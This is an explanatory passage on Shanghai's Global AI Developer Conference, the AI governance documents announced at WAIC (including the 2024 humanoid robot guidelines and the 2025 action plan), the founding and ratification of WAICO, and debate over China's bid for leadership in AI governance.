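The Global AI Developer Conference is the association's most substantial event, which the profile describes as a "brand activity" separate from the four parts of WAIC. At an early edition, held in Lin-gang on 25 and 26 February 2023, the city presented an algorithm park and a robot manufacturing centre, according to Lin-gang Special Area's *AI facilities debut at global AI conference in Lin-gang*.

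The association announced the 2024 Global Developer Conference, which took place in Xuhui on 23 and 24 March with 10,000 square metres of exhibition space. About 35,600 developers attended in person, according to China Daily's *Shanghai to host AI-related global conference* (2025). The 2025 edition ran from 21 to 23 February, and organizers expected about 100 developer communities to take part. Xinhua's *Shanghai to host 2025 Global Developer Conference* (2025) names the association as the organizer.

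Official descriptions differ on whether the Global Developer Conference is part of WAIC. Shanghai Municipal Government's *2024 Global Developer Conference coming to Shanghai* (2024) says it "originated from" WAIC and is "an important section" of it. But the conference has its own name, dates and venues, and WAIC's main programme has included separate developer forums. It is best understood as a separate event that grew out of WAIC and remains under the guidance of WAIC's committee.

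The series appears to have continued as the Global Developer Pioneers Summit, which took place in December 2025 and from 27 to 29 March 2026. The 2026 programme had three competitions, more than 50 workshops and presentations of WAIC innovation projects. State-owned investors, including INESA, came to meet developers, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Summit spotlights AI innovation, ecosystem development* (2026).

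The city gave two accounts of who organized that summit. In February, Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai to host global AI developer summit* (2026) listed the WAIC committee, the Commission and Xuhui district as organizers "in collaboration with" the association. In March, Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai to boost AI innovation at developer summit* (2026) described the same three bodies as guiding the summit and the association as hosting it. The March version is more precise about the roles and fits Xinhua's description of the 2025 conference. It also gives the association a more senior role than any it is known to have held at WAIC itself.

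## Governance announcements at the conference

Governments, professional societies and industry groups have used WAIC to announce rules or principles for AI. Most of these documents are voluntary, and only the agreement that founds WAICO can create legal obligations between states. The association's name appears on a set of guidelines for humanoid robots.

| Kind of document | Main example | Issued by | Addressed to | Legal force |
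|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary guideline | Guidelines for Humanoid Robot Governance, 6 July 2024 | Five Shanghai bodies, including the association | Organizations that study, make, use or govern humanoid robots | None |
| Declaration | Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance, July 2024 | The conference and its High-Level Meeting | The international community in general | None |
| Government action plan | Global AI Governance Action Plan, 26 July 2025 | The conference and High-Level Meeting, with the text on the Chinese foreign ministry's website | Governments, international organizations, companies, researchers and citizens | None |
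| Agreement between states | WAICO agreement, 16 July 2026 | 29 countries at the first signing | Its member states | Binding on members once in force |

### From Xi's letter to the High-Level Meeting

Governance has been a theme of WAIC since the first conference in September 2018, when Xi Jinping sent a letter calling AI a "development opportunity" that would bring "new issues" in law, security, employment, ethics and governance. He wrote that countries would have to cooperate to deal with these issues, according to *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* (Thome, 2026), an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation, a US research institute. The letter set no rules, but it showed that China's leader supported the city's event.

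Shanghai bodies issued several early documents on AI governance. China Electronics News' *上海出台《人形机器人治理导则》* (2024) lists an initiative on AI and the future rule of law, a statement on the responsibilities of young people, and guidelines on AI safety and law. The article does not date them or connect them with the association, which could not have issued any before 2020.

The central government became more involved in 2024, when the conference added the High-Level Meeting and the foreign ministry became a host. Xi had proposed a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, and the conference gave China a yearly occasion to promote it. *Building global solidarity to advance AI for good* (He, 2025), published in the Communist Party newspaper *People's Daily*, called the 2025 event "a major step in advancing" that initiative.

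The first High-Level Meeting produced the *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office, 2024). Its opening paragraphs describe "unprecedented challenges, especially in terms of safety and ethics" and call on countries to develop AI while keeping it safe, reliable, controllable and fair. The declaration has five themes: AI development, safety, a system of governance, public participation and literacy, and quality of life.

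Thome writes that the declaration's "signatories" agreed to these aims, but the text opens with an unspecified "we", and there is no known list of countries that signed it. It is safer to read the declaration as a statement by the conference than as a promise by particular governments. It had some influence on later Chinese policy, since the 2025 action plan repeats its four goals of safety, reliability, controllability and fairness.

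### The humanoid robot guidelines

Two days after the 2024 conference opened, its forum on the rule of law presented the Guidelines for Humanoid Robot Governance. The agenda on NetEase, a Chinese web portal, gave the presentation six minutes. Five bodies had signed:

- the Shanghai Law Society
- the National and Local Humanoid Robot Innovation Centre
- the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Industry Association
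- the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Standardization Technical Committee
- a Shanghai court research base for the digital economy, in Jiading district

According to China Electronics News, the Law Society led the drafting of the humanoid guidelines, and the association and three other organizations co-signed them. English-language reports overstated the association's part. Oitzman (2024), citing the *South China Morning Post*, reported in *China proposes guidelines for future humanoid development* that five industry organizations had drafted the guidelines. OODA Loop's *China's laws of robotics* (2024) also credits all five with writing them. The association may have commented on drafts, but its documented role is co-signatory.

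The signatories had close ties to one another and to the industry. By 2025 the association and the standards committee had the same secretary-general. The innovation centre also develops robots. Humanoid Robots (Shanghai), the company that runs it, presented its full-size robot Qinglong at WAIC on 4 July, two days before the guidelines came out.

The guidelines have 30 articles in Chinese and English, which the Shanghai Law Society published in full as *全网首发|《人形机器人治理导则》*. These articles matter most to makers:

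- Article 7: they should keep improving the transparency of a robot's AI models, so that people can understand and control its decisions.
- Article 17: developers, makers, sellers and users must meet their legal obligations. The industry should also set up bodies for ethics research and compliance review.
- Article 19: a robot should follow preset rules and must not change its goal or method without authorization.
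- Article 20: design and manufacture should include stronger protection of privacy and data.
- Article 21: a warning and emergency system should guard against the illegal use of robots by makers or users.
- Article 22: developers should build in risk warnings and a background interrupt function. This would let them stop a robot that its user cannot control and that is breaking, or may break, the law or ethical norms.
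- Article 25: robots should undergo safety assessment and certification before use, regular checks during use, and recycling at the end.

Article 22 is the most concrete demand because it would require developers to build a particular function, but it sets no response time and no test of whether the function works. Oitzman noted in July 2024 that humanoid robots had no official safety standard, so each buyer had to assess the risks itself. The guidelines could not fill that gap because they contain no measurements that a buyer could check.

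Under Article 18, users should receive training and must not use robots illegally, but the article does not specify who should provide the training. OODA Loop's English report, however, includes training among the makers' tasks. The text also has an article on public education, which is meant to prevent "inappropriate emotional dependence" on robots.

The guidelines, which a trade body signed, also promote the industry. Seven articles encourage investment, demonstration projects, shared standards, patent protection and a global partnership programme. The chapter on global governance proposes a regular worldwide safety report, a think tank and a database of cases.

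Under Article 30, organizations anywhere in the world may sign the guidelines, and those that do apply them voluntarily. Nobody is assigned to check compliance, and there is no penalty for ignoring the guidelines. Shi Weidong of the Law Society, who presented the guidelines, expected more signatures and revisions, and the society planned to publish regular updates. He hoped the process would prepare the way for a standardized legal document.

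There is little sign of adoption. No further signatory or revised version has come to light, although a company could have signed without publicity.

The national government has started its own work on standards. The *List of Members of the First Standardization Technical Committee on Humanoid Robots* (2026), published by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), names a ministry official as chair. The deputy chairs include Jiang Lei of Humanoid Robots (Shanghai) and representatives of the robot makers Unitree and AgiBot.

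In February 2026, China released its first national framework of standards for humanoid robots, which includes safety and ethics, according to TechNode's *China releases first national standard framework for humanoid robots and embodied AI* (2026). The ministry then proposed writing at least 100 key standards by 2028 and invited public comments until 23 September, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). The company's seat on the committee is a link to the 2024 guidelines, but it does not show that the ministry drew on them.

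WAIC's 2026 standards forum began drafting global guidelines on industrial "embodied intelligence", meaning AI that acts through machines such as robots. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Global guidelines on industrial embodied intelligence drafting begins* (2026) lists perception, planning, cooperation between machines and interaction with people among the guidelines' subjects.

### The action plan and company pledges of 2025

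At the opening of the 2025 conference on 26 July, Premier Li Qiang warned of an emerging AI "monopoly" and presented the proposal for WAICO. The conference published the Global AI Governance Action Plan the same day.

The 13-point plan calls on governments, international organizations, companies, research institutes, civil groups and individual citizens to cooperate, according to the Chinese text on Huanqiu. Those addressed therefore include trade bodies such as the association. The plan's principles include fair access, safety and controllability, respect for national sovereignty, and an emphasis on development.

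The plan's first three points concern building digital infrastructure, lowering technical barriers and using AI in more industries. The examples include manufacturing, medicine, education, farming and poverty reduction. The introduction links the plan to the UN's Pact for the Future and its Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation.

No country took on a legal duty under the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2025). The plan attributes its publication to the conference and the High-Level Meeting, not to states that adopted it. It is best understood as Chinese government policy presented as an international appeal.

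The opening ceremony also introduced the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Key global AI governance initiatives unveiled at WAIC 2025* (2025) lists the center's tasks as building countries' capacity and coordinating policy. In 2026, the conference's main documents included two more action plans, one on cooperation and development and one on the ethical governance of AI, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026).

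In 2025, a national industry body, the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, issued a separate pledge called the China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework. The alliance's secretary-general, Yu Xiaohui, presented it with representatives of Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and other institutes. Yu also heads the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-linked research academy. The framework added international cooperation and precautions against the risks of the most advanced AI to voluntary commitments from December 2024.

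Secrss (2025), a Chinese cybersecurity news site, reports that the academy planned to work with the signatory companies to put the commitments into practice through disclosure and testing. Like the robot guidelines, the framework is voluntary, but leading companies signed it and an organization was in charge of the follow-up. The Shanghai association was not among the bodies named at the launch, and its only known pledge at WAIC is the robot guidelines.

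### WAICO

In July 2025 WAICO was only a proposal, although some news reports described it as an existing organization. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*, for example, says Li "unveiled" a new international body. China was still "tentatively considering" Shanghai for the headquarters, according to Xinhua's *Chinese government proposes creation of global AI cooperation organization* (2025). The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the government was stepping up its preparations.

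Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, the day before WAIC opened. Foreign minister Wang Yi signed for China, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended. Under the agreement, WAICO is an independent intergovernmental organization headquartered in Shanghai, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. It aims to promote cooperation and global governance and to keep AI development beneficial, safe and fair.

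The signatories came from Asia, Africa, Latin America and Europe, and included Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia and Laos. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* also lists Brazil, Serbia, Cuba and Venezuela, among others. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica.

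The agreement covers WAICO's purpose, functions, structure, membership and decision-making, according to Xinhua. The news agency also sets out three priorities:

1. Help developing countries build their AI capacity through training, joint research and technical cooperation.
2. Match countries' needs with available technology, and support practical projects and open-source AI.
3. Support the UN's role and carry out the Global Digital Compact.

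WAICO's main functions include harmonizing technical standards and making different systems work together, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) from the RCC, a regional communications body for post-Soviet states. Common standards could affect what companies build, even if WAICO never regulates those companies directly.

So far, though, Chinese officials have described WAICO as a forum for cooperation, not a regulator. Xinhua, citing unnamed sources, reported that membership would not restrict cooperation with outsiders or put "unnecessary" limits on a country's AI development. The agreement may bind members to the organization's own rules, but this assurance makes WAICO unlikely to impose strict safety requirements on AI developers soon.

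WAICO was still being set up in November 2026. China's legislature approved ratification on 6 November, according to the text of the decision in Beijing Daily. Three days later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China was the first country to ratify. He added that 38 countries had become founding members and that China would push to get the organization running, Xinhua reports. The known signings add up to 37. The missing one may be a country whose signing drew no attention, or China itself if the original 29 did not include it. It is unclear how many ratifications the agreement needs to enter into force.

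### A voice for developing countries or a bid for leadership?

WAIC grew out of China's domestic AI policy. The 2017 national plan aimed to make China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. Shanghai's plan for 2019–2021 called for using the conference to attract resources from around the world, as Thome describes. By the time China wanted a place to promote its views on governance, WAIC was already a yearly event with foreign guests, a large exhibition and the support of several ministries.

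The success of Chinese AI companies made the conference a more useful venue for governance announcements. DeepSeek's R1 model drew worldwide attention in January 2025, and Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on the eve of the 2026 conference. Both companies publish models that others can download and adapt, which gives China something to offer countries that cannot build their own. In *China narrows AI gap, challenges US influence*, Zheng (2026) describes "open source" and "inclusive AI" as the main themes of Beijing's argument.

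Xi attended WAIC for the first time in 2026. In his speech on 17 July, he promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminar programmes. According to bne IntelliNews' *Xi positions China to challenge US grip on global AI rules* (2026), he warned that unequal access to AI could cause "new historical injustices" and called open-source AI a "rare historic opportunity". He also objected to "overstretching" national security, which Ng and Chan (2026), in *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*, read as a rebuke to US limits on sharing technology.

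Chinese officials present these announcements as a way to give developing countries a say and a share of the benefits. In 2025, Xinhua's sources called the WAICO proposal a response to the "Global South", or developing countries. WAICO's membership and its emphasis on training fit that account. The 2026 conference drew 432 foreign speakers, as well as official representatives of 102 countries and international organizations, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026).

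Thome sees the conference as a means for China to pursue global leadership, with WAICO as part of an alternative to a Western-led order. Hürriyet Daily News' *'Marathon at F1 speed'* (2025) similarly reported that China was presenting itself as a "clear alternative" to the United States, and Semafor's *Xi Jinping casts himself as leader of new AI world order* (2026) made the same point about Xi's speech. In KrASIA's *Xi dabbles in AI diplomacy at Shanghai forum with Thai, Cambodian PMs* (2026), George Chen of the Asia Group, an advisory firm, said that Beijing now uses WAIC to deliver its main messages on AI. He thought uncertainty over US export controls on Anthropic's Claude models gave China a chance to appear the more stable partner.

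Some of Thome's evidence is weaker than the rest. She contrasts the 2026 conference with earlier years, when Elon Musk, Eric Schmidt and Henry Kissinger took part. But Kissinger died in 2023, and the absence of a few famous Americans is a poor measure of US participation. She also treats the online audience's growth, from about 253 million in 2020 to over 2 billion in 2024, as a sign that China's message is succeeding abroad, but those totals do not show how many viewers were outside China.

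There is a strong case that China is seeking leadership in AI governance. It proposed WAICO, will host it and was the first to ratify it, and Xi used its launch to criticize US policy. Shanghai's vice-mayor, Chen Jie, called the 2026 conference "China's first high-level diplomatic event in the AI sector", according to the Shanghai Municipal Government.

The two readings are compatible, because China can gain influence by offering training and technology that poorer countries want. Developing countries will have a real voice only if they can shape WAICO's decisions, including those that China opposes. That depends on its voting rules, its funding and who runs its secretariat, none of which the official announcements have explained.
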